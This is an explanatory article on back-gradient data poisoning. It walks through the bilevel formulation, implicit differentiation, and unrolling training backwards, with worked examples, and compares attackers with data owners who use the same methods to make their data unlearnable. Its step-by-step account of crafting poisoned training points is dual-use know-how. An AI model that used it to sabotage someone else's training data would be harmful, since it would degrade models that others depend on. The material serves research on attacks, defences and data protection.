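# Back-gradient data poisoning and its use to protect data from machine learning

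## Setting the problem: who changes the data, how much, and to what end

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves worse. Back-gradient poisoning chooses the alteration by computing how the model's error after training would change if a training example changed slightly, then moving the example in the direction that raises the error. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) introduced it as an attack in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* and tried it on spam filters, malware detectors and classifiers of handwritten digits. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) addressed the same underlying problem on behalf of a data owner, a company that publishes images and does not want competitors to train on them.

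### Training, and the data it needs

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple spam filter might have one parameter per word, which sets how strongly that word counts towards classifying an email as spam. Even the small image network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has more than 450,000 parameters. Each training example pairs an input (the email) with a label (spam or not spam). The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and training searches for parameters that make the loss on the training examples small.

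The usual search method is gradient descent. For example, a model with a single parameter, *w*, might predict that every parcel takes *w* days to arrive. Four past parcels took 1, 2, 2 and 3 days, and the loss is the average squared difference between *w* and those times. If *w* starts at 0, the slope of the loss there is −4, so the loss falls as *w* rises. Moving *w* against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size brings it to 0.4. The slope is now −3.2, and the next step brings *w* to 0.72. Further steps bring *w* towards 2, the average of the four times, where the slope is zero and training has reached its optimum. In a model with many parameters, the slope becomes a list with one entry per parameter, called the gradient, but the step is the same. In practice, people often stop training a large network well before the slope reaches zero, which matters a good deal when calculating the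 effect of a poisoned example.

A low loss on the training examples may only mean that the model has memorised them, so practitioners hold back two other sets of data. They use the validation set during development, for instance to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the model will do on new inputs.

A poisoner also needs to keep validation and test data separate. The poisoner measures the damage on validation examples while crafting the data, so the finished points are fitted to those examples. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that validation error is therefore a biased estimate of the true error, and they report results on separate test data. The attacker in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) maximises the loss on a validation set, and the paper also reports the error on a test set to show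 that the effect carries over. A data owner should be wary of any protection tested only on the data used to build it.

### The two-level problem

A poisoned point is a training example that someone has altered or added so that a model trained on it behaves worse. Suppose an attacker can add one record to the four parcels, with any delivery time *x* from 0 to 10 days. The trained model now predicts the average of the five delivery times, *w* = (8 + *x*)/5. The attacker measures the model's error on one clean validation parcel, which took 2 days. With *x* = 0, the model predicts 1.6 and its squared error is 0.16. With *x* = 10, it predicts 3.6 and the squared error is 2.56, the largest the attacker can cause.

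In this example, the attacker controls only *x* and cannot change *w* directly, so the attacker has to work out how each candidate *x* would affect training. The result also depends heavily on the permitted range. Widening it to 100 days lets the same single record push the prediction to 21.6 and the squared error to about 384.

Muñoz-González and colleagues write the general problem in two lines. With their notation slightly simplified, it is:

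$$D_c^{\star} \in \arg\max_{D_c' \in \Phi(D_c)} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_c', \, w)$$

It is easiest to start with the lower line, which describes the victim's training.

- $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean part of the training data. In the example, it is the four parcels.
- $D_c$ is the set of points the poisoner controls, before any change, and $D_c'$ is a changed version of it. The sign $\cup$ pools the changed points with the clean ones.
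- $w$ stands for any candidate parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, which may include a penalty on large parameters.
- "arg min" means the value that makes the loss smallest, and $\hat{w}$ is that value: the parameters with which training ends. The sign $\in$ means "is one of", since several values may tie.

The upper line describes the poisoner's choice.

- $\Phi(D_c)$ is the set of all changes the poisoner may make. In the example, it is the range from 0 to 10.
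- $D_{\text{val}}$ is the clean validation data, and $L$ is the loss of the trained model on it, without any penalty term.
- "arg max" means the choice that makes this loss largest, and $D_c^{\star}$ is the resulting poisoned data.

The lower line is the inner problem and the upper line is the outer problem. Together they form a bilevel optimisation problem. It is difficult because the poisoned data $D_c'$ do not appear in $L$ and affect the validation loss only through $\hat{w}$, so the poisoner has to know how a small change in a training example affects the outcome of training. The derivative that captures this is the outer gradient, and the 2017 paper contributed a more efficient way to compute it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, adds that the two levels conflict, because one minimises a loss and the other maximises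 a loss on data from the same distribution. Training a deep network can also end with many different sets of parameters, and the outer problem must use the set that training actually reached, even if others are equally good solutions.

Later work still uses this formulation. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) regard the other poisoning methods they review as heuristic approaches to the same problem. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) starts from the same formulation for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

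### What has to be fixed first

The two lines don't specify what is in $\Phi$, who sets the labels, or how the poisoner knows $D_{\text{tr}}$ and $\mathcal{L}$. Two papers can both solve the poisoning problem but differ on all three, which makes their results hard to compare.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes poisoners who can replace some examples outright from those who can only shift examples by a bounded amount. For images, the bound is usually a perturbation budget on every pixel. A budget of 8/255 means that no pixel value moves by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization* instead gives the attacker a total budget for the whole attack. Some data need a different kind of limit, so *Train in Vain* (2026), which protects collections of computer code, requires that every altered program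 still compiles and does what it did before.

In some systems, the poisoner can set the labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts, so a malicious user can supply false labels. In other systems, the labels come from elsewhere. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of attackers who submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, which labels them using antivirus signatures. Poisoning that leaves the correct labels in place is called "clean-label". The 2017 back-gradient attack is not clean-label, because the attacker picks a label at the start and then changes only the input. A wrong label does some harm by itself, so a fair experiment has to compare the crafted points with points that are only mislabelled.

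Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish three settings by what the attacker knows. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Few real attackers have all of this, but the setting gives an upper bound on the damage. With surrogate data, the attacker knows the algorithm but not the training data, so they collect similar data and train a copy of the model. With a surrogate model, the attacker has the training data but not the algorithm, so they craft the poisoning points on a different model. This attack relies on transfer, meaning that points crafted on one model also harm another.

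Many papers use the looser terms white-box, grey-box and black-box, whose meanings need checking in each paper. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, while Cinà and colleagues also apply it to attackers who know part of the training data or something about the model. Fowl and colleagues call their first experiments grey-box because they knew the victim's architecture and optimiser but not its starting parameters. They then test separately on architectures and training procedures they did not know when crafting the data, and these tests are more informative for a data owner.

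**What kind of error.** The two lines above describe an error-generic attack, in which the attacker tries to make the model wrong in any way. In an error-specific attack, the attacker tries to cause a particular mistake, such as reading a handwritten 8 as a 3. This requires only a small change to the mathematics. The attacker relabels the 8s in the validation set as 3s and then *minimises* the loss on those false labels, so that the trained model agrees with them. The attacker can choose which errors to cause independently of whose inputs are affected.

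The error-generic problem in the two lines above describes an availability attack, which lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general. An error-specific attack can be narrower, doing little harm beyond the inputs it is aimed at, such as the 8s. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact and produces the attacker's chosen output only when an input carries a planted trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen test inputs without changing its other behaviour. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to an already trained model, so no poisoning is involved.

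### The attacker and the owner

An attacker typically adds or alters a few per cent of a dataset that belongs to someone else. Cinà and colleagues consider attacks that need to control a large share of the training set "very demanding", because victims gather data from many sources and no single outsider supplies most of it. This objection is sensible for attacks, but it is much weaker when the data's owner makes the changes.

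The owner can change every example before release. In the notation above, $D_c$ is then the owner's whole dataset, and $D_{\text{tr}}$ is empty if the trainer uses no other data. Fowl and colleagues study this case. They make a small, bounded change to each image, keep all the labels, and aim to make the data "effectively worthless to competitors". Data treated like this are now usually called unlearnable examples. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) place them close to availability poisoning and say they differ mainly in intent, which is protection rather than sabotage. The intent does differ, but it does not appear in the equations, and the practical differences matter more to an owner.

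One of these is timing. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses, stresses that the owner controls the data only until release and cannot adjust the protection afterwards. The trainer acts after release, and *Train in Vain* assumes one who can pick the model, preprocess and purify the data, and even have a language model rewrite the code. Assumptions about what is known of the victim also differ. Full knowledge of the victim is the informative worst case for an attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues observe that the demanding case for a protection is an unknown victim, because owners can rarely inspect the system that will process their data.

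| | Attacker | Data owner |
|---|---|---|
| Data under control | A few per cent of someone else's training set | All of their own data, which may be a small part of the trainer's |
| Permitted change | Anything that gets past the victim's checks | Small enough that people can still use each example |
| Labels | Sometimes the attacker's choice | Usually unchanged |
| Hardest realistic test | Limited knowledge of the victim | Unknown model, and a trainer who tries to undo the change |
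| Success | The model does worse than it would have without the poisoned points | The trainer gains little or nothing by using the data |

Papers most often blur the distinction in the last row, between damaging a model and denying it data. The two need different baselines. In an invented example, a trainer's own clean photographs give a model that is 85% accurate, and adding the owner's photographs unaltered would raise this to 92%. If adding the protected versions leaves accuracy at 85%, the trainer has gained nothing from them and the owner has succeeded, but an attacker who wanted to damage the model would have failed. If accuracy drops to 60%, the owner has both denied the data and damaged the model. If it rises to 90%, the trainer has gained five of the seven points that the unaltered photographs would have added, so the protection has mostly failed, even if a model trained only on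 the protected photographs would be useless.

Real trainers mix data from different sources, but the standard experiment perturbs the entire training set, as *When Priors Backfire* (2026) acknowledges. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) mixed existing kinds of unlearnable example with an equal number of clean ones from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It found that test accuracy could reach 92.51%, and concluded that this defeats the purpose of the protection. *When Priors Backfire* ran a similar test and concluded, more mildly, that models had learned little from the protected data, because adding them raised accuracy only a little over training on the clean data alone. With its own method, accuracy fell slightly when 10, 20 or 30% of the data carried the protection. The 92.51% figure alone doesn't show which reading is right,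 because a model trained only on the clean half would already do well, and the protection fails only to the extent that adding the protected half improves on that.

*Train in Vain* counts a protection as effective when unauthorised fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) brings no meaningful gain over the original model, which is the right baseline. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) adds the stricter requirement that protected data be of no help across multiple tasks, because the owner does not know what the trainer wants the data for. The two-level problem as written contains one validation loss for one task, so even a perfect solution protects only against the use the owner anticipated.

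Detection also affects the two parties differently. NIST notes that availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics, because accuracy drops so far. An attacker fails if the victim then finds the poisoned points, removes them and retrains, but an owner loses nothing if the trainer discards the protected data, because the owner's goal is to keep the data from being used. The owner fails only if the trainer finds a way to learn from the data anyway.

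## Computing the gradient when training reaches an optimum

An attacker and a data owner both need the outer gradient, which measures how the trained model's validation loss changes when a training example changes slightly. They could estimate it by changing the example a little, retraining and measuring the loss again. But a small image of 784 pixels can change in 784 separate ways, so a single gradient would require 784 extra training runs. Before 2017, researchers avoided these runs with implicit differentiation, which needs only one trained model, provided that training has reached an optimum.

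### From a zero slope to a formula

Let $x_c$ be a poisoned point with a fixed label, and $\hat{w}$ the parameters after training. At an optimum, the slope of the training loss is zero for every parameter:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, \hat{w}) = 0$$

The clean training data also enter $\mathcal{L}$, but they stay fixed, so the notation leaves them out. If $x_c$ now moves a little, the slope at the old parameters is no longer zero. Retraining brings it back to zero, so the parameters must move just far enough to cancel the slope that the moved point introduced. Differentiating the condition with respect to $x_c$ puts this into symbols:

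$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = 0$$

The first term is the slope introduced by the moved point, and the second is the change in slope from the parameters' own movement. Solving for $\partial \hat{w}/\partial x_c$ and applying the chain rule gives the outer gradient, here in the notation of Muñoz-González and colleagues:

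$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\right)\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1} \nabla_w L$$

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- $\nabla_w L$ is the slope of the validation loss, with one entry per parameter.
- $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the training loss curves. The formula uses its inverse because parameters move only a little where the curve is sharp, and a long way where it is nearly flat.
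- $\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$ records how much each feature of the poisoned point, such as a pixel, affects the training slope of each parameter.
- The minus sign is there because the parameters' movement cancels the new slope.

For some models, such as kernel support vector machines, predictions also depend directly on the training points, so the full formula has an extra term.

The attack then repeatedly trains the model, computes the outer gradient, moves the point a step in that direction, and brings it back into the permitted range if necessary. It stops when the validation loss hardly rises any more.

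### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. It trains on a clean point with input 1 and label 1, and on a poisoned point with input $x$ and label −1. The training loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(wx+1)^2$$

The validation data consist of one clean point, again with input 1 and label 1, so the validation loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. The slope of the training loss is $(w-1) + x(wx+1)$, and setting it to zero gives the exact optimum:

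$$\hat{w} = \frac{1-x}{1+x^2}$$

At $x = 1$ the two training points have the same input and opposite labels, so training gives $\hat{w} = 0$, and the validation loss is 0.5. The slope of the validation loss is $w - 1 = -1$, the Hessian is $1 + x^2 = 2$, and the mixed derivative is $2wx + 1 = 1$. The trained parameter therefore changes at a rate of $dw/dx = -1/2 = -0.5$, and the outer gradient is $(-1) \times (-0.5) = 0.5$. Since this is positive, raising $x$ slightly increases the validation loss. Solving the training problem again at $x = 1.1$ confirms this, giving a validation loss of 0.546, close to the 0.55 estimated from the gradient.

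Further steps bring $x$ to $1+\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41, where $\hat{w}$ is about −0.21 and the validation loss reaches its maximum of about 0.73. A point further out has so much leverage that a slightly negative $w$ is enough to fit its label, and at $x = 10$ the validation loss falls to 0.59. With the parcels, the most damaging record was at the edge of the permitted range, but here pushing the point as far as possible would do less harm.

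### What researchers attacked this way

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied the method to support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Each training point lies on the margin, on the wrong side of it or on the correct side, and the derivative is valid only while every point stays in its group. The attack therefore moves the poisoned point in small fixed steps and updates the classifier after each one. If the poisoned point ends up on the correct side of the margin, it no longer affects the classifier and the attack stalls.

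The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images. Adding a single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The image began as a digit with the wrong label, and Biggio and colleagues found that optimising it did much more harm than the wrong label alone. In one case, the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it resembled a 1. These were illustrative runs on a very small training set, and results varied a lot between runs.

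In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, while LASSO penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects a few features. The absolute value has no single slope at zero, but at an optimum, the condition that the training objective has zero slope determines which slope to use.

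The task was to detect malware in PDF files from counts of 114 keywords, with 300 training samples. Adding 75 poisoned points, a fifth of the resulting training set, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20% and ridge regression's error by slightly less. Poisoning less than 5% of the data was enough to make LASSO's choice of features overlap with its original choice about as much as a random choice would. The attack worked about equally well when Xiao and colleagues crafted the points on similar data instead of the victim's own.

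In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) extended the method to convex learners in general, meaning those whose training loss has no local minimum above its lowest value. They used the implicit function theorem, which gives the conditions under which the zero-slope condition defines the parameters as a smooth function of the data. For an unconstrained learner, the main requirement is that the Hessian has an inverse. Their attacker instead aims to steer training towards a chosen model while changing the data as little as possible. In one experiment, they altered the features of 4,601 emails so that a spam filter learned to ignore the word "credit". By their measure of total change, the attack required 232 units, compared with 390 for deleting the word's counts.

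Their linear regression example shows how much the best attack depends on how changes to the data are measured. Records of the number of days each year that a Wisconsin lake was frozen show a downward trend over the twentieth century, and the attacker wants to hide it. The best attack spreads small changes over many years if change is measured by the sum of squared changes, but alters a single year if it is measured by the sum of absolute changes.

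A neural network's training loss isn't convex, but it can be when only the last layer is trained. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used the same inverse-Hessian calculation to estimate how individual training examples affect a prediction. They froze all but the top layer of an image network that distinguished dogs from fish, then altered training images in ways that people could not see. Changing two training images for each test image flipped the prediction on 77% of 591 test images, and changing ten flipped all but one. These alterations shifted the features that the frozen layers passed to the last layer by about the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class. This is targeted poisoning of a convex layer, and a victim who retrained the whole network would also change those features.

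### The cost of the inverse

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. A spam filter with 55 parameters has a Hessian of about 3,000 entries. The Hessian of a network with 450,000 parameters, like the one Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked, has about 200 billion entries, which take up roughly 800 gigabytes at four bytes each.

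Two changes make the calculation much cheaper. The first is to avoid the inverse. The formula only needs the inverse multiplied by $\nabla_w L$, so it is enough to find the one vector $v$ that satisfies

$$\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right) v = \nabla_w L$$

and then to compute $-(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,v$. In the one-parameter example, $2v = -1$ gives $v = -0.5$, and the outer gradient is again 0.5. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for such systems, improves a guess for $v$ round by round. Each round uses the Hessian only to multiply a vector.

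The second change is to compute that product without building the Hessian. A Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the training slope changes as the parameters move along a vector $z$, so two slopes are enough to estimate it:

$$\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right) z \approx \frac{\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(\hat{w} + hz) - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(\hat{w})}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number. In the example at $x = 1$, the training slope is 0 at $w = 0$ and 0.02 at $w = 0.01$. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives 2, the correct Hessian. The same method works for the mixed derivative. Memory use now grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, and each product takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradient calculations.

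### Unfinished training and many optima

The formula still assumes that the training slope is zero, even if the products are calculated with less computation. If training in the one-parameter example stops at $w = 0.3$ instead of 0, the formula gives an outer gradient of 0.56. But the true effect of moving $x$ then depends on where training started and how many steps it took, and neither appears in the formula. A small error may be harmless, but Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that loose stopping rules can make the gradient too imprecise to use, and that training a large network precisely enough may require too much computation.

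Non-convex training causes a separate problem, even if it runs to the end. Suppose the model predicts $uvx$, with two parameters $u$ and $v$ in place of $w$, like a tiny network with two layers. Doubling $u$ and halving $v$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the optimum is a curve of equally good pairs. The training loss is flat along that curve, so the Hessian has no inverse. A point with zero slope may also be a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions. And a network retrained on slightly different data can end at a different minimum, while the formula describes only a smooth shift of one optimum. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory does not hold for non-convex models but report that approximations can still be informative, and later researchers built approximate versions for deep networks.

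Some convex problems also have several equally good optima. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* handles these by adding small terms to the training loss that make the optimum unique, then shrinking them as the attack proceeds. Its poisoning experiment used a linear regression with 100 training points and let the attacker shift the training outcomes by a limited total amount. The attack raised the average test error to 13.3, compared with 10.7 for the best of a set of random changes. The regression's ridge penalty already made the optimum unique, so the experiment shows that the attack works but is a weak test of how the method handles several optima.

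### Searching for the worst possible attack

Even when convex training reaches its exact optimum, following the outer gradient leads only to a nearby peak of the validation loss. In the one-parameter example, a poisoned point that starts at $x = -0.5$ moves to about $-0.41$ and stops, with a validation loss of only 0.02. It cannot reach the much higher peak at $x = 2.41$ because the loss falls to zero in between.

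*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* aims to find the most damaging attack and prove that no other attack does more damage. It keeps the zero-slope condition as a constraint and searches over the poisoned points and the model's parameters together. A ridge penalty makes the training optimum unique, so only the parameters that training would produce satisfy the constraint. The solver divides the possible values into regions and computes an upper bound on the loss that an attack in each region can cause. It discards regions whose bound is below the loss from the best attack found so far. If the overall upper bound falls to that attack's loss, no attack can do more damage.

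The paper first tests attacks found by a local solver, started from five random points on each of eight datasets. These attacks cut accuracy by up to 0.29, and finding them took less than a second on average on all but one dataset. None of the 128 one-hour runs of the global search proved an attack optimal. With the paper's new formulation, the upper bound on the loss an attack could cause remained 4.2 to 78.3% above the loss from the best attack found. For example, on a breast cancer dataset with 5% poisoning, the best attack found caused a loss of 45.6 and the upper bound was about 73.8, so the worst possible attack could cause a loss anywhere between the two.

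The local solver did not use the gradient steps described above, but both methods can stop at a local peak. An attack found by either method therefore shows only that at least that much damage is possible, and an auditor who finds a small effect can't rule out a stronger attack. The local solver's attacks may still be close to the worst possible. On Spambase, a standard collection of emails, they caused average losses of about 908 with 5% poisoning and 998 with 20%, over five random splits of the data. The hour-long searches, which used only one of those splits, found attacks with losses of 913 and 999.

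These ceilings limit the loss on the clean training data, and that loss can change without much effect on accuracy. On Spambase, the extra poisoning raised the loss from 908 to 998, but the drop in test accuracy stayed at 0.26 to 0.27.

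## Computing the gradient by running training backwards

The implicit formula assumes that the gradient of the training loss is exactly zero, and few neural networks are trained to that point. Unrolling treats training as a fixed list of steps and applies the chain rule to each. It gives the exact effect of a training example on the model those steps produce, whether or not they reach an optimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues took this approach from researchers who had used it to tune models. They also adopted a memory-saving trick, but their version is less exact than their paper suggests.

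### One step at a time

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates the parameters as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)$$

The poisoned point $x_c$ affects $w_{t+1}$ in two ways. It appears in the slope at this step, so moving it changes $w_{t+1}$ directly, at a rate of $-\eta$ times the mixed derivative $\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$. It was also used in every earlier step, so $w_t$ already depends on it. A small change in $w_t$ changes $w_{t+1}$ by the same amount, minus $\eta$ times the Hessian times the change in $w_t$.

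The outer gradient has to add up the direct effects of all $T$ steps, after carrying each one through the steps that follow it. A single backward pass does this:

```
TRAIN
w[0] = starting parameters
for t = 0, 1, ..., T-1:
    w[t+1] = w[t] - η × (training slope at w[t])

GO BACK
dw = slope of the validation loss at w[T]
dx = 0
for t = T-1, ..., 1, 0:
    dx = dx - η × (mixed derivative at w[t]) × dw
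    dw = dw - η × (Hessian at w[t]) × dw
return dx
```

Throughout the backward pass, `dw` is the rate at which the final validation loss changes with the parameters at the current point in training. At the end of training, this is the slope of the validation loss. The first line of the backward loop adds one training step's contribution to the data gradient `dx`. The next line passes `dw` back through the same step, from the parameters after it to the parameters before it. The lines must run in this order because the contribution is computed from the value of `dw` after the step. When the loop has gone through every step, `dx` is the outer gradient.

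Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, proved that this procedure returns the exact derivative. The procedure also works beyond plain gradient descent, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, derived the same backward pass for any algorithm whose next state is a smooth function of its current state.

Both second-derivative tables appear only in products with `dw`, so the algorithm can compute Hessian-vector products instead of the full tables. The backward pass takes time proportional to the number of training steps, as training does.

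### Three steps by hand

In the one-parameter example with the poisoned point at $x = 1$, the training slope is $2w$, the Hessian is 2 and the mixed derivative is $2w + 1$. Suppose training starts at $w = 1$ and takes three steps of size 0.1. Each step multiplies $w$ by 0.8, so its successive values are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512.

The slope of the validation loss at the end is $0.512 - 1 = -0.488$, and the backward pass starts from there.

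| Training step | $w$ before the step | Mixed derivative | `dw` after the step | Contribution to `dx` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.64 | 2.28 | −0.488 | 0.111 |
| Second | 0.8 | 2.6 | −0.390 | 0.102 |
| First | 1 | 3 | −0.312 | 0.094 |

Without rounding, the contributions add up to 0.306. Retraining with $x = 1.01$ gives nearly the same answer. The validation loss after three steps is 0.1222 instead of 0.1191, a rate of about 0.309.

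The implicit formula gave 0.5 for the same point because it measures the effect on a model trained to its optimum, whereas 0.306 is the effect on a model trained for three steps. Each figure is correct for its model, and both have the same sign, so an attacker using either would move the point in the right direction.

With more steps, the unrolled gradient overshoots 0.5 and then falls back towards it. It is 0.638 after ten steps, 0.546 after 20 and 0.500 after 50. It overshoots because raising $x$ also increases the curvature of the training loss, so $w$ falls faster. While training is unfinished, a faster fall leaves $w$ further from 1, the value that fits the validation point, and this raises the validation loss. The effect disappears as $w$ approaches its optimum.

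A long unrolling in effect computes the inverse Hessian by ordinary multiplication, without solving any equations. Near the optimum, the mixed derivative is about 1 and `dw` starts at about −1, so the contributions are 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, each 0.8 times the one before. The Hessian is 2, and the contributions add up to its inverse, 0.5.

*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that computes the same derivative forwards, by tracking how $w$ depends on $x$ as training runs. In the example, that dependence is 0 at the start, then −0.3, −0.5 and −0.628. Multiplying the last value by −0.488 gives 0.306, as before. The forward method needs no record of earlier parameters, but its running time grows with the number of quantities to differentiate. For an image of 784 pixels, it has to track 784 dependences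 for every parameter. The backward pass carries only one value per parameter because it starts from a single number, the validation loss.

### Moving the poisoned point

The backward pass replaces the implicit formula inside the attack's outer loop:

```
choose a starting point x and its label
repeat:
    train for T steps with x in the training data
    run the backward pass to get dx
    x = clip(x + s × dx)
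until the validation loss hardly rises
```

Here `s` is the size of the outer step, and `clip` moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. If $x$ can be at most 1.2 and `s` is 1, the first update takes $x$ from 1 to 1.306, and clipping brings it back to 1.2. The validation loss after three training steps rises from 0.119 to 0.189. A victim who trains to the optimum on this point also does worse, with a loss of 0.585 instead of 0.5, even though the gradient came from only three steps. With many pixels, a short unrolling can also get the gradient's direction partly wrong, which this example can't show because $x$ is a single number.

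Muñoz-González and colleagues optimise one point at a time, and cycle through the points repeatedly if there are several. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) still uses a backward pass through shortened training, followed by clipping. Its models predict numbers instead of classes, so the label is also a number, and the attack can adjust it using the gradient with respect to the label.

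The number of training steps has to be fixed in advance. If training stopped when the slope fell below some threshold, a slight change in $x$ could add or remove a step, and the final parameters would jump. A derivative may not exist where the parameters jump, which is Domke's main reason for fixing the number of steps.

### From tuning models to poisoning them

Domke was working on image models that find an output by minimising a function with adjustable parameters. To remove noise from a photograph, for example, such a model searches for the clean image that gives the function its lowest value. That search is the inner problem, and choosing the parameters is the outer one. Implicit differentiation required solving the inner problem accurately for every training image. On a small denoising task, Domke found that tolerances looser than one part in 10,000 gave bad search directions for the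 outer problem.

Domke instead ran the search for a small fixed number of steps and differentiated through those steps. On the small task, 15 steps of the better methods gave about the same error as the implicit approach, with much less computation. On a larger task, labelling the parts of outdoor scenes, each method could use ten million gradient evaluations, which took several days on an eight-core computer. The implicit method completed only a few rounds of learning in that time.

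In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015), Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams applied the method to the whole training of a neural network to tune its hyperparameters, the settings people normally choose before training, such as the step size. In one experiment they adjusted 800 step sizes at once, with separate values for each layer's weights and biases at every training step.

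Maclaurin and colleagues also pointed out that the training data are another set of hyperparameters. Starting from ten blank images, labelled 0 to 9, they adjusted all 7,840 pixels to lower a model's loss on 10,000 validation images of handwritten digits. The results look roughly like digits. This was two years before the poisoning paper. A poisoner does the same calculation with the sign reversed, adjusting the pixels to raise the validation loss.

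Their experiments also revealed a problem that more accurate arithmetic does not solve. When they trained a small network for 50 steps with a large step size, the final loss varied so erratically that its gradient was little use for predicting the effect of any but the smallest change. To avoid this, they started with small step sizes and stopped the outer loop when the gradient began to grow. A poisoner working on a network that trains erratically would have the same problem.

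Franceschi and colleagues used the backward pass to clean data instead. They corrupted the labels of 2,500 of 5,000 training images of digits, gave each training image its own weight, and used the outer gradient to adjust the weights to improve the model's performance on clean validation images. The weights of corrupted images tended towards zero, so the method could identify many of them. An auditor with a trusted validation set could use the same calculation to look for harmful examples, although random label errors are easier to find than points crafted to avoid detection.

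Muñoz-González and colleagues turned the method into an attack in 2017. The attack worked on linear models and small neural networks, and most of their experiments used 60 to 200 training steps. The example code from Imperial College London and the University of Cagliari, where most of them worked, covers two linear classifiers and one small network, which only have to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart.

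### The memory problem

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. In the example, this means storing 1, 0.8 and 0.64. For a large network, this history can be far bigger than the model. Maclaurin and colleagues consider a network with one gigabyte of parameters that trains for tens of thousands of steps. At 20,000 steps, the history would take up 20 terabytes.

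General-purpose software for differentiating programs needs even more memory, because it also stores the intermediate results within each step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that differentiating directly through training would take terabytes even for a model of handwritten digits. Going back one training step at a time avoids storing the intermediate results, because the program can recompute them from the parameters at the start of the step. But it still has to keep those parameters for every step, and *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) lists the backward method's memory use as proportional to the number of steps times the number of parameters.

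Domke stored every parameter vector, which was reasonable for 15 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues wanted to run training in reverse instead. If the program can compute $w_{t-1}$ from $w_t$, it can recover each parameter vector as needed during the backward pass and then discard it. Muñoz-González and colleagues adopted this idea and credited it to both earlier papers, although Maclaurin and colleagues say that Domke's method kept every parameter vector.

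The 2017 attack may not have needed to save memory. A network with 450,000 parameters takes up 1.8 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so storing the parameters at each of 1,000 training steps would take only 1.8 gigabytes. Anyone repeating the attack on small models can store the whole history and avoid the errors that come with reversing the training.

### Undoing plain gradient descent

To undo a step of gradient descent, the program has to add back what the step took away:

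$$w_t = w_{t+1} + \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_c, w_t)$$

But the slope on the right is the slope at $w_t$, which is still unknown. The pseudocode in the 2017 paper uses the slope at $w_{t+1}$ instead, which is a close approximation if the slope changes little within a step. In the example, reversing from 0.512 this way gives 0.614, 0.737 and 0.885, while the true values are 0.64, 0.8 and 1.

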